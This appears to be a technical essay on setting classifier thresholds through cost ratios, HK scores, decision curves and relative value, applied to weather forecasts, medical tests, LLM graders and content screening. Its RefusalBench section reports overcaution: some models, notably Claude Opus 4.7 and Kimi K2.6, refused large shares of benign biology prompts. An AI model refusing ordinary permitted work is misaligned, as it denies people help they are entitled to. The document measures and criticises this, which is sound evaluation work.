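HK does not have this problem, since its threshold depends only on the base rate. But maximizing HK minimizes the total cost only if a miss costs (1 − π)/π times as much as a false alarm. Youden wrote in 1950 that his index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this holds only when half of the population has the disease. At other base rates the index gives one error more weight than the other, as it did with misses for Finley's tornadoes. Smits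 doubts that an oncologist would think a missed lung cancer less serious in a man than in a woman because lung cancer is more common among men.

Smits does see a use for HK in screening. When a disease is rare, a positive test often leads only to a doctor's appointment, so a low threshold does little harm. When the disease is common among the people tested, a positive result may lead to surgery, so a higher threshold is better. This is a fair defence of the direction HK moves the threshold, but not of the exact cost ratio it implies.

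A balanced test set can hide the same assumption. When half the cases are events, accuracy equals balanced accuracy, so the threshold with the highest accuracy also has the highest HK. An evaluator may choose that threshold believing that misses and false alarms are equally bad. But if 1% of cases are events in real use, that threshold is right only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

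### Two cut-offs for the same avalanches

For the nearest-neighbour avalanche forecasts described earlier, the choice of score changes k, the number of similar past days with an avalanche that it takes to forecast another. Ebert and Milne read the best values off the published curves:

| | Base rate | Best k by HK | Best k by Heidke | Cost ratio implied by HK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 7% | 2 | 3 | 13 |
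| Scotland | 20% | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The Heidke score's cut-offs are higher because its threshold is above π whenever fewer than half the cases are events and the forecasts do better than chance. Ebert and Milne conclude that forecasters should use HK's cut-offs.

The last column makes that conclusion harder to accept. It implies that a missed avalanche is 13 times as bad as a false alarm in Switzerland but only 4 times as bad in Scotland, simply because the base rate of avalanches is higher in the Scottish records. The costs might differ between the two countries, but nobody measured them.

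Ebert and Milne describe a decision whose costs are easier to see. At Rogers Pass in Canada, more than 130 avalanche paths threaten a 40 km stretch of the Trans-Canada Highway, and someone has to decide whether to close it. A needless closure is very expensive, while an avalanche on an open road is expensive and may kill people. A manager could estimate the cost of a closure and the harm from an avalanche on an open road, and the cut-off should follow from those estimates. Neither estimate depends on how many days a year have avalanches.

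### A worked example

Suppose a classifier scores 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The scores of harmless outputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0, and those of harmful outputs follow one with a mean of 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1. Dividing one normal curve by the other gives the likelihood ratio at a score x:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = e^{2x-2}$$

HK is highest where this equals 1, at x = 1, halfway between the two means. There H is 84.1% and F is 15.9%, so HK is 0.683. The classifier makes 84 hits, 16 misses and 1,571 false alarms.

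If a false alarm costs one unit and a miss costs 10, the total cost at the HK threshold is about 1,730 units, with 1,571 from false alarms and 159 from misses. Never acting would cost only 1,000 units, for 100 misses, so the classifier does worse at this threshold than no classifier, despite its respectable HK.

The cost rule puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 9.9, which corresponds to a score of 2.15 and a probability of 9.1%. The classifier then makes 44 hits, 56 misses and 158 false alarms, at a cost of about 716 units. It misses 40 more harmful outputs than before, which costs 400 units, but it avoids more than 1,400 false alarms.

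The next table gives the cost of each policy at three cost ratios, to three significant figures:

| Policy | Threshold on p | Ratio 10 | Ratio 99 | Ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | – | 1,000 | 9,900 | 100,000 |
| Always act | – | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Maximize accuracy | 50% | 908 | 8,940 | 90,300 |
| Maximize Heidke | 16.4% | 750 | 6,850 | 68,600 |
| Maximize F1 | 16.1% | 748 | 6,810 | 68,200 |
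| Maximize HK | 1% | 1,730 | 3,140 | 17,400 |
| Follow the cost rule | Varies | 716 | 3,140 | 7,120 |

At a cost ratio of 99, the HK threshold is best, because (1 − π)/π is 99. At a ratio of 1,000 it is too strict, because the 16 misses alone cost almost 16,000 units, while acting on every output would cost 9,900. The best policy at that ratio flags well over half of the harmless outputs and misses only one or two harmful ones.

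The F1 and Heidke thresholds do well at a cost ratio of 10 only because they imply a ratio of about 5, which happens to be close to 10. At a ratio of 1,000, they cost almost seven times as much as acting on everything.

### Relative economic value

Total costs are hard to compare between users whose losses differ in size. Relative economic value, which Richardson set out in a journal article in 2000, puts them on a common scale. It divides what a user saves by following the forecasts by what the same user would save with perfect forecasts:

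$$V = \frac{E_{\text{climate}} - E_{\text{forecast}}}{E_{\text{climate}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Each E is an average expense per case. A user who knows only the base rate always acts or never acts, whichever is cheaper, so E_climate is the smaller of C and πL. A user with perfect forecasts acts only when the event is coming, so E_perfect is πC. A user who follows real forecasts pays C for every yes and L for every miss. V is 1 for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts that save nothing compared with using the base rate alone, and negative for forecasts that leave the user worse off than that.

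V is highest for users whose C/L equals the base rate, and its value there is HK. To see this, set L to 1 and C to π. Always acting and never acting then cost the same, π, and perfect forecasts cost π². The real forecasts cost π[πH + (1 − π)F] for acting and π(1 − H) for misses. Subtracting these from π and simplifying gives

$$V = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)(H-F)}{\pi(1-\pi)} = H - F$$

In the worked example, at a cost ratio of 99, the classifier reduces the cost from 9,900 to 3,140. This saving of 68.3% matches its HK of 0.683. Users with this cost ratio benefit most because the base rate alone gives them no reason to prefer acting to not acting.

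HK is therefore the value of the forecasts to the user whom they help most. Other users can get much less. A user gains from following yes-or-no forecasts, instead of never acting, if precision is greater than C/L. The same user gains, instead of always acting, if the event follows less than a share C/L of the no forecasts. V is positive only between these two limits. For Finley, they are 0.9% and 28%:

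| C/L | Cheaper policy without forecasts | Value of Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Always act | −0.69 |
| 1.8% | Either | 0.52 |
| 10% | Never act | 0.39 |
| 28% | Never act | 0 |
| 50% | Never act | −0.86 |

The limits are 27 percentage points apart, and this distance is Clayton's score. HK gives the height of the value curve and Clayton's score gives its width, so the two can differ without either being wrong. The last row, where both errors are equally costly, corresponds to Gilbert's objection of 1884.

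Forecasts given as probabilities help more people than yes-or-no forecasts, because each user can choose a threshold instead of accepting the forecaster's. Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS* gives an example using ensemble forecasts, made by running a weather model many times, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A user with a C/L of 0.1 got 40% of the value of perfect temperature forecasts by acting whenever the probability was at least 10%, but got no value by waiting until it was above 50%.

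These figures describe past forecasts. CAWCR warns that users may benefit less in future if conditions change, if they chose the threshold from too small a sample, or if the probabilities are not calibrated.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers use a closely related measure. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), because the usual measures of a diagnostic model's accuracy do not take clinical consequences into account. They start with the threshold probability, p_t, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. The odds at this threshold state how many hits one false alarm is worth, and net benefit subtracts false alarms from hits at that exchange rate:

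$$\text{net benefit} = \pi H - (1-\pi)F\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Vickers and colleagues derive p_t from the largest number of biopsies a doctor would be willing to do to find one aggressive prostate cancer. If that number is 10, p_t is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means that missing such a cancer is 9 times as bad as doing one needless biopsy. They compare net benefit to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars. The doctor has to convert needless biopsies into cancers found before subtracting, just as the importer has to convert one currency into the other.

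Their example is a group of men with raised levels of a blood marker, 10% of whom have aggressive cancer. A second test has a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%. At a threshold of 10%, its net benefit is

$$0.1\times0.4 - 0.9\times0.1\times\tfrac{1}{9} = 0.04 - 0.01 = 0.03$$

Using the test is as good as finding 3 cancers per 100 men without a single needless biopsy. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, and includes the policies of acting on everyone and on no one for comparison. Three points on the curves for this test are:

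| Threshold | Use the test | Biopsy everyone | Biopsy no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.035 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.018 | −0.125 | 0 |

A man who would accept a biopsy at a 5% risk should skip the test and have the biopsy, because his risk would be 6.9% even after a negative result. For thresholds between 6.9% and 31%, using the test is better than always or never having a biopsy. The lower limit is the share of negative tests that miss a cancer and the upper limit is the test's precision, so they are the same limits as for relative value.

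Net benefit and total cost always rank policies in the same order, because total cost is n × C_FN × (π − net benefit) and only net benefit depends on the policy. In the worked example with a cost ratio of 10, the net benefit is −0.0073 at the HK threshold, for a total cost of about 1,730, and 0.0028 at the best threshold, for a total cost of about 716.

Vickers and colleagues argue that confidence intervals matter little here. If one bus route has taken 30 minutes on average and another 35, someone in a hurry should take the first, even if the difference is not statistically significant. This is right when one of the two must be chosen now and neither is more expensive or difficult to adopt. The argument is less helpful to an evaluator who could label more cases before deciding, and Vickers and colleagues accept that intervals can show whether more research is needed. The bus passenger also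 chooses between only two routes, while someone tuning a threshold may pick the best of hundreds of candidates.

### When people disagree about the costs

Often nobody knows the cost ratio, or the people affected disagree about it. Knowing that a miss is worse than a false alarm only puts the threshold somewhere below one half, which in the worked example could mean flagging anywhere from about 15 outputs to nearly all 10,000. Smits is therefore too optimistic in suggesting that it is enough to know which error is more important to avoid.

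A rough range is much more useful than a ranking. Suppose that everyone in the example accepts a cost ratio between 10 and 50. The best thresholds at the two ends are 9.1% and 2.0%. A compromise at 4.3%, which is right for a ratio of about 22, gives these costs:

| Threshold | Cost if the ratio is 10 | Cost if the ratio is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% | 716 | 2,950 |
| 4.3% | 801 | 2,400 |
| 2.0% | 1,140 | 2,170 |

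With the compromise threshold, the total cost of errors is about 12% above the minimum if the true ratio is 10 and 11% above it if the true ratio is 50. With a threshold set for the wrong one of these two ratios, it is 36% or 60% above the minimum, depending on which ratio is true. People whose estimates of the ratio differ by a factor of five can therefore still agree on a threshold that works fairly well for all of them.

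Decision curves apply the same idea to a choice between models. Vickers and colleagues plot the prostate example only up to 20%, because they think it unreasonable to demand a risk above that before accepting a biopsy. If one model has the highest net benefit at every threshold that people defend, they can adopt it without agreeing on a threshold, but if the curves cross within that range, the best model depends on the threshold they choose.

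Loveday and colleagues found such a crossing in thunderstorm forecasts from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. They used a Murphy diagram, which plots the average cost of errors against the user's threshold. Meteorologists had edited the output of an automated system, often keeping probabilities just below 30% to match a separate outlook. The edited forecasts were better than the automated ones for users with thresholds from 30% to 53%, but worse for those with thresholds from 22% to 29%.

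#### Averaging over thresholds

Someone who wants a single number can average the costs over many thresholds. The Brier score does this. It is usually defined as the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. To see the connection with costs, take a user with threshold t, who loses t from a false alarm and 1 − t from a miss. These are the costs for which t is the right threshold. If the event occurs after a forecast of p, every user whose threshold is above p misses it. Their losses add up to

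$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

If the event does not occur, users with thresholds below p raise false alarms, and their losses add up to p²/2. Doubling the losses gives the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so the Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally.

Weighting all thresholds equally is seldom what anyone wants for rare and serious events. Half of the thresholds belong to users who think a false alarm is worse than a miss. Users who think a miss is 10 to 1,000 times worse than a false alarm have thresholds between 0.1% and 9.1%, which make up only 9% of the range. In Richardson's example, heavy rain occurred in 2% of cases. The forecasts' Brier score was only 6% better than that of always forecasting the base rate, yet the users they helped most got about 60% of the value of perfect forecasts.

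The logarithmic score, another common measure, puts much more weight on thresholds near 0, but Loveday and colleagues point out that it also does so near 1. They recommend choosing a score whose weights match the decisions at stake. An evaluator could average only over the thresholds that somebody involved is willing to defend.

#### Limiting one kind of error

People who can't agree on the costs of errors may still agree on a limit, such as a false alarm rate of at most 1%, and catch as many events as possible within it. Teams that screen outputs often work this way because they have a limited number of reviewers. In the worked example, this limit allows 99 false alarms and produces 37 hits. The odds against an event are 99 to 1 and the likelihood ratio at the cut-off is 14.2, so the choice is optimal if a miss costs 99/14.2, or about 7, times as much as a false alarm.

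A limit on misses leads to a very different threshold. If the classifier must catch 95% of the harmful outputs, it raises almost 3,600 false alarms, and this threshold is optimal if a miss is about 360 times as bad as a false alarm.

Limits are easy to state and check, but the cost ratio they imply changes with the base rate. If harmful outputs became ten times rarer, the 1% limit on false alarms would imply a cost ratio of about 70 instead of 7. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore calculate the implied ratio and recalculate it when the base rate changes.

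### Putting a price on catastrophe

The cost rule is easiest to accept when both kinds of error cost money and happen often. Many people object to using it for events that could kill thousands.

One objection is that no number of false alarms is equivalent to a mass killing, so a cost ratio has no meaning. Another is that, even if a ratio exists, estimates of it could differ by a factor of a million, which is too much for any compromise to settle. A third is that the rule minimizes the average cost over many decisions, which Richardson names as a limitation of the cost-loss model, along with its assumption that all consequences can be expressed as numbers. Losses even out for a road authority that decides every winter night whether to grit the roads, but not for someone who may suffer one irreversible loss, as could happen after the release of a dangerous AI model.

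Setting the cost ratio also raises a question of fairness, because those who bear the cost of false alarms, such as a company that delays a product, are often not those who would suffer from a miss. The company could set the ratio too low even if it calculated honestly from its own losses.

The usual reply is that anyone who chooses a threshold implicitly weighs misses against false alarms, even if they refuse to state the weights. Vickers and colleagues point out that nobody can use a predicted risk to make a decision without some threshold, and Smits argues that any cut-off is optimal for some cost ratio. Someone who acts at a probability of 1% but not below it behaves as if a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm. At a threshold of one in a million, the ratio is 999,999. If a miss were infinitely worse than a false alarm, the threshold would be zero and one would have to act whenever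 the event was possible at all, which hardly anyone does, even when lives are at stake.

The reply is right about behaviour, except that a threshold is not optimal at any cost ratio if it falls on a part of the ROC curve that lies below the straight line between two other points on the curve. The implied cost ratio describes what someone did, but it does not show that the ratio was right or that anyone chose it. A threshold may come from a law, a promise or the number of reviewers on duty. The calculation also needs a calibrated probability. If experts cannot say whether the chance of a catastrophe is 1% or 0.01%, the implied cost ratio could be about 100 or about 10,000.

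The concern about irreversible losses is easier to accommodate, because Richardson extends the cost-loss model by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the user. For a user who fears ruin, a miss means a much larger loss of utility than its cost in money would suggest. The rule keeps the same form, but the threshold is lower. This does not settle how large the loss of utility is or whose utility should count, so people who disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be will still disagree about the threshold. They can at least calculate the cost ratio that each proposed threshold implies and ask the person proposing it to defend that ratio.

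## Choosing a grader and comparing models with it

To find out how often a model produces harmful outputs, an evaluator usually has a grader label thousands of them and reports the share labeled harmful. This share depends on the grader as well as on the model. In the earlier example from Collot and colleagues, two graders labeled the same 1,000 responses. Here are their full results:

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct negatives | H | F | HK | Accuracy | F1 |
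|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 63 | 133 | 20 | 784 | 75.9% | 14.5% | 0.61 | 84.7% | 0.45 |
| Grader B | 47 | 69 | 36 | 848 | 56.6% | 7.5% | 0.49 | 89.5% | 0.47 |

B has the higher accuracy and F1, but A has the higher HK. Collot and colleagues argue that evaluators who want to compare models should choose A.

### How a grader distorts a rate

A grader flags a share H of the harmful outputs and a share F of the harmless ones. If π is the true rate of harmful outputs, then

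$$\text{measured rate} = \pi H + (1-\pi)F = F + \text{HK}\times\pi$$

Grader A would flag 14.5% of outputs from a model that never produces a harmful one. It would flag 15.1% for a model with a true rate of 1% and 15.7% for a model with a true rate of 2%, a difference of only 0.61 percentage points. For the same two models, grader B would flag 8.0% and 8.5%, a difference of 0.49 points. If a grader's H and F are the same for both models, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by HK.

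False alarms raise the measured rate and misses lower it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two cancel at only one true rate, F/(F + 1 − H), which is 38% for grader A and 15% for grader B. Each grader overstates the rate of harm for models whose true rate is below its figure and understates it for models above.

When harm is rare, nearly all of the error in its measured rate comes from false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If the true share is 0.1% and the grader's false alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flagged content is harmless and the measured share is nearly double the true one. Missing a tenth of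 the violations would lower it by much less.

### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for π gives the true rate:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{measured rate} - F}{\text{HK}}$$

W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. If grader B flags 8.5% of a model's outputs, the corrected rate is (8.5% − 7.5%)/0.49, or about 2%.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of H and F, which come from a golden set of limited size. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. With m for the measured rate, n for the number of outputs graded, and N₁ and N₀ for the numbers of events and non-events in the golden set, it is

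$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{\text{HK}^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2F(1-F)}{N_0} + \frac{\pi^2H(1-H)}{N_1}\right]$$

If grader B labels 10,000 outputs from a model with a true rate of 2%, the standard error of the corrected rate is 1.8 points, almost as large as the rate. Grading a million more outputs would hardly help, because most of the error comes from estimating F on 917 harmless responses. If people instead labeled 1,000 random outputs without a grader, the standard error would be 0.4 points.

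Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected grader beats using the same number of human labels alone. If the grader misses events as often as it raises false alarms on non-events, its HK must be at least 0.71 even when half of the outputs are events. By the same formula, HK must be above 0.96 when 2% of the outputs are events. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, and none was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. The calculation assumes that the labels are used for only one model. Reusing a golden set for twenty models saves a lot of labeling, so the correction may be worthwhile even with a weaker grader.

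A small HK magnifies errors in the corrected rate, because the formula divides by HK. At an HK of 0.1, an error of one point in F becomes an error of about ten points in the corrected rate. At an HK of zero, the grader flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so the measured rate contains no information about the true one.

The corrected rate can also be negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, because the measured rate may fall below F by chance. With grader A, this would happen in about 40% of samples of 500 outputs from a model with a true rate of 0.5%. Evaluators often replace a negative value with zero, but that does not show that the model is harmless.

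A measured rate of zero calls for the same caution. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied graders for agents that carry out transactions. One grader reported a defect rate of zero but caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. The paper concludes that a rate of zero cannot put any limit on the true rate without separate human labels, but this is too strong if H is known. With an H of 0.2, finding no defects in 1,000 independent outputs would put the true rate below 1.5% with 95% confidence. The paper's figure of a fifth cannot be used as H here, though, because it refers to types of defect rather than individual turns in a conversation.

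### When the grader treats models differently

Comparing two models should be easier than measuring either one, because F cancels when we subtract one measured rate from the other. The true difference is then the measured difference divided by HK. This works only if the grader has the same H and F for both models.

Suppose two models both have a true rate of 1%, but one writes in a style that raises grader B's false alarm rate from 7.5% to 8.5%. Their measured rates will differ by about one point, and dividing by an HK of 0.49 increases the difference to about two points, even though the models are equally harmful. Grading more outputs would make the evaluator more confident in this wrong result without correcting it.

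Collot and colleagues assume that error rates stay the same across models, but they note that this might not be true because model graders sometimes favour outputs from themselves or from related models. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, relies on a similar assumption. Its grader had an H of 87.1% and an F of 3.2% when classifying pairs of review comments as similar or not. The golden set contained no pairs in which both comments came from humans, but the study used the same H and F to correct the rate for such pairs, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption".

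Fiedler (2026) tests the assumption in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions whose correct answers are known. The event here is a correct answer. Gemma 3 12B was in fact 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. The grader, Mistral Large, had an HK of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. These are the estimates of Gemma's advantage:

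| Method | Estimate (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected rates | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same H and F for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate H and F for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected rates put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction put it much further ahead. Separate corrections made the two models almost equal, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

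PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference, does not divide by HK. It starts with the rate among outputs that people have labeled. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the grader's rate on all outputs and its rate on the labeled ones, choosing the fraction to make the variance small. If the grader is useless, the fraction is close to zero and the human estimate is nearly unchanged. In this case PPI++ found the better model but overstated its advantage, and its interval excluded the true value.

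Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference is biased if the share of events among the labeled outputs differs from the share among the outputs being measured. The Rogan-Gladen correction does not have this problem. An evaluator who has only an old golden set in which harmful outputs are overrepresented can therefore use the correction but not PPI++, which needs a new, labeled random sample of each model's outputs.

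Fiedler recommends estimating HK separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. An interval that excludes zero is clear evidence against using one correction for both models, but an interval that includes zero is only weak evidence that doing so is safe. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large as grader had an HK of 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference just included zero. The true difference in the two models' accuracy was only 0.3 points, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval from −15.6 to −3.0.

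### Does the highest HK identify the best grader?

Collot and colleagues base their case for HK on the formula for the measured rate. A grader with a higher HK shrinks true differences less, so they expect it to rank models more reliably. They also ran 100,000 simulations, each with three graders and five models:

1. They drew each grader's H and F independently, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.
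2. They drew each model's true rate of violations from between 1% and 50%.
3. Each grader labeled a sample of outputs from every model. The best grader was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order.
4. They scored the graders on a separate golden set, and checked how often the grader with the highest score was also the best one.

(The main text gives sample sizes of 200 outputs per model and 800 golden responses, while the appendix gives 2,000 of each for the same results.)

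| Score used to choose the grader | Chose the best grader | Average loss in pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (same ranking as HK) | 75.2% | 3.3 points |
| Macro-F1 (average of F1 for each label) | 70.7% | 4.9 points |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 6.7 points |
| F1 | 61.7% | 9.4 points |

The first assumption favors HK. If H and F are independent and uniform, half of all graders have an H below their F, so they flag a larger share of harmless outputs than of harmful ones. Such graders tend to rank models in reverse order, and their negative HK makes them easy to identify. Evaluators seldom have to choose between graders this bad. The true rates also average about 25%, far above the rate of serious harm in most models. When Collot and colleagues repeated the simulations with rarer events in the golden set, balanced accuracy still led to the smallest loss, but they did not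 change the rates of the models being compared.

#### Signal and noise

The argument from the formula considers only how large the measured difference is. Sampling noise matters too, and it depends on the grader. A single label varies with a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)), where m is the measured rate. Below 50%, a grader with more false alarms has a higher m and therefore noisier labels. The ability to separate two models depends on the ratio

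$$\frac{\text{HK}\times\text{true difference}}{\sqrt{m(1-m)}}$$

where m is now the average of the two measured rates. With n outputs per model, the expected difference is this ratio times √(n/2) standard errors. Collot and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their counts for graders A and B are enough to do it. The last two columns show how many outputs per model it takes for the expected difference to reach 1.96 standard errors.

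| True rates of the two models | Ratio, A | Ratio, B | Outputs needed, A | Outputs needed, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 0.0170 | 0.0178 | 27,000 | 24,000 |
| 10% and 11% | 0.0151 | 0.0148 | 34,000 | 35,000 |
| 20% and 21% | 0.0138 | 0.0129 | 40,000 | 46,000 |

Although its HK is lower, Grader B is slightly better at telling a true rate of 1% from one of 2%, because it raises about half as many false alarms. Above a true rate of about 7%, the other grader is better. A perfect grader would need only about 1,100 outputs to tell 1% from 2%, so both graders are poorly suited to this task.

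The golden set is also too small to establish which grader has the higher HK. The difference is 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.07 if the graders' errors are independent. Both graders labeled the same responses, so the real standard error is probably smaller, but calculating it would require knowing which responses each grader got wrong.

The choice matters more in Collot and colleagues' second example, where graders check whether responses follow a required format. The first grader has an H of 25% and an F of 2.5%, for an HK of 0.225. The second has an H of 20% and no false alarms in 800 cases, for an HK of 0.20. They recommend the first. By the ratio above, telling a rate of 1% from 2% would take about seven times as many outputs with the first grader as with the second, and the first remains worse until true rates reach about 60%. The second grader has the higher accuracy, so accuracy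 is a better guide than HK in this example.

When harm is rare, the grader with the higher HK can be much worse at comparing models. A grader with an H of 95% and an F of 10% has an HK of 0.85, while one with an H of 50% and an F of 0.1% has an HK of 0.50. But to distinguish a model whose outputs are harmful 1% of the time from one whose outputs are harmful 2% of the time, the first grader needs about 10,600 outputs per model and the second needs about 2,600.

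Evaluators who know roughly what rates to expect can calculate the ratio for each grader and choose the grader with the highest. When harm is so rare that almost all flags are false alarms, the ratio is proportional to HK/√F, so halving F helps as much as raising HK by 41%. Dobi and colleagues do something similar at Pinterest, tuning the grader's instructions for the lowest F that keeps H above a set minimum. They usually report the uncorrected rate and apply the correction once F reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

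HK is still a sensible choice when rates are moderate or unknown, and it is much safer than F1 for comparing graders tested on different golden sets. No score corrects for a grader whose error rates differ between models, because the ratio holds only if H and F are the same for every model.

### Scoring models by what they refuse

A model that refuses some requests and answers others is a classifier, so HK can also score models directly. A refusal counts as a yes, and the event is a dangerous request, meaning one the model ought to refuse. The refusal rate is again F + HK × π, but π is now the share of dangerous requests in the test, which whoever writes the test chooses. A model that refuses everything gets the highest refusal rate but an HK of zero.

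Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *RefusalBench*, which tests 19 models on 141 biology prompts, five times each. The prompts come in 47 groups of three. Each group describes the same protein-design task for three targets:

- a benign target, which is a human protein with no biosecurity flags
- a borderline target, from an organism that requires high-containment laboratories or is on a World Health Organization priority list
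- a dual-use target, from an organism under the strictest controls, or a toxin

One group, for example, asks for a protein that binds to a common human cancer target, to a tuberculosis protein and to a bacterial toxin. Other models graded whether each response was a refusal.

Weidener and colleagues count a refusal of a dual-use prompt as a hit and a refusal of a benign prompt as a false alarm, and they leave borderline prompts out of HK. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by overall refusal rate but had the highest HK, 0.787, because it refused 81.7% of dual-use prompts and only 3.0% of benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts overall, 94.6%, but had an HK of 0.038 because it refused benign and dual-use prompts at nearly the same rate.

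HK fell from 0.667 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7. Both versions refused every dual-use request, so H could not rise, but the share of benign requests refused rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompts changed in the other direction. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration. They did not test disguised or adversarial requests, so the score would not reflect any benefit the stricter policy had against those.

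#### Is refusing dual-use research a hit?

The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin could be used in a treatment or a diagnostic test, and a scientist working on such a protein would regard a refusal as a false alarm. A developer who cannot verify who is asking might still want the model to refuse. The scores depend greatly on whether these refusals count as false alarms, which the benchmark cannot settle.

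Weidener and colleagues therefore give a second definition of HK. They wrote 15 further prompts that explicitly ask for help with optimizing something harmful and have no defensive or medical purpose. In the second definition, refusing one of these is a hit, refusing a benign prompt is a false alarm, and the dual-use prompts don't count. A third possibility, which they do not consider, is to count refusals of both benign and dual-use prompts as false alarms. The last column calculates this from their figures:

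| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | Harmful refused | HK, first definition | HK, second definition | HK if dual-use refusals are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 | 0.970 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.379 | 0.064 | −0.13 |
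| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 | 0.922 | 0.86 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores poorly under the first definition and excellently under the others, because it seldom refused dual-use research but nearly always refused explicitly harmful requests. Grok ranks first under the first two definitions but fifth under the third. The decline from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 appears under all three, because it comes from refusals of benign requests, which none of the definitions counts as hits.

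Weidener and colleagues prefer the first definition because they think distinguishing dual-use from benign requests for the same task is harder and more relevant to biosecurity. That is a good reason to measure the difference, but it doesn't make every dual-use refusal correct. The second definition has a clearer event but far fewer cases. Even a model that refused all 15 harmful prompts could have a true hit rate as low as 80%, if repeats of the same prompt don't count as separate cases.

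The definition of a refusal also affects the scores. Weidener and colleagues' results include indirect refusals, in which the model deflects or answers a narrower question, but their description of the method excludes these and counts empty or off-topic responses instead. GPT-5.4 Mini refused 42% of dual-use requests under the first definition and would have refused 31% under the second. Neither definition counts partial answers as refusals, and Gemini gave partial answers to 64% of the dual-use requests. Some of these might contain a full protocol followed by a disclaimer, and others only harmless background.

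The scores measure the service a user reaches, which may include more than the model. For all 15 harmful prompts, the Claude models' refusals came back as content filter blocks, so Weidener and colleagues warn against treating the Claude results as a measurement of the models alone.

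## Setting thresholds for classifiers that screen requests and outputs

The content filter behind the Claude refusals in RefusalBench is a screening classifier. A grader only measures a model, while a screening classifier interrupts real users, nearly all of whom want nothing harmful. A developer can set its threshold in six steps:

1. State what happens when the classifier flags something.
2. Estimate the base rate of harmful requests in real traffic.
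3. Fix a cost ratio, or a false alarm budget (the highest false alarm rate that the developer will accept).
4. Calibrate the threshold on one sample, which means finding the score that fits the cost ratio or the budget.
5. Check H and F on another sample.
6. Monitor both after release, and recalibrate when the traffic changes.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a classifier has an H of 95% and an F of 1%, and one request in 10,000 is harmful. A million requests then give these counts:

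| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| **Not flagged** | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

HK is 0.94, but only 0.94% of the flags are right. Catching the last five harmful requests would raise that share to only 0.99%. For half of the flags to be right, F would have to drop to about one in 10,500.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If it blocks the request, the developer refuses about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one, which makes sense only if a miss is more than 105 times as bad as a false alarm. If it sends the request to a second classifier, a false alarm uses a little computing time. If it sends the request to a person who takes two minutes to read it, a million screened requests create about 336 hours of work. Closing accounts on the basis of flags that are wrong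 99% of the time would be indefensible. A developer can therefore use several thresholds on the same score, with a low one for further checks and a higher one for blocking.

The base rate is hard to measure when harm is this rare. If reviewers label 10,000 random requests and find nothing harmful, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. They learn more from the same effort by labeling a larger share of the high-scoring requests, then weighting each label to correct for the uneven sampling.

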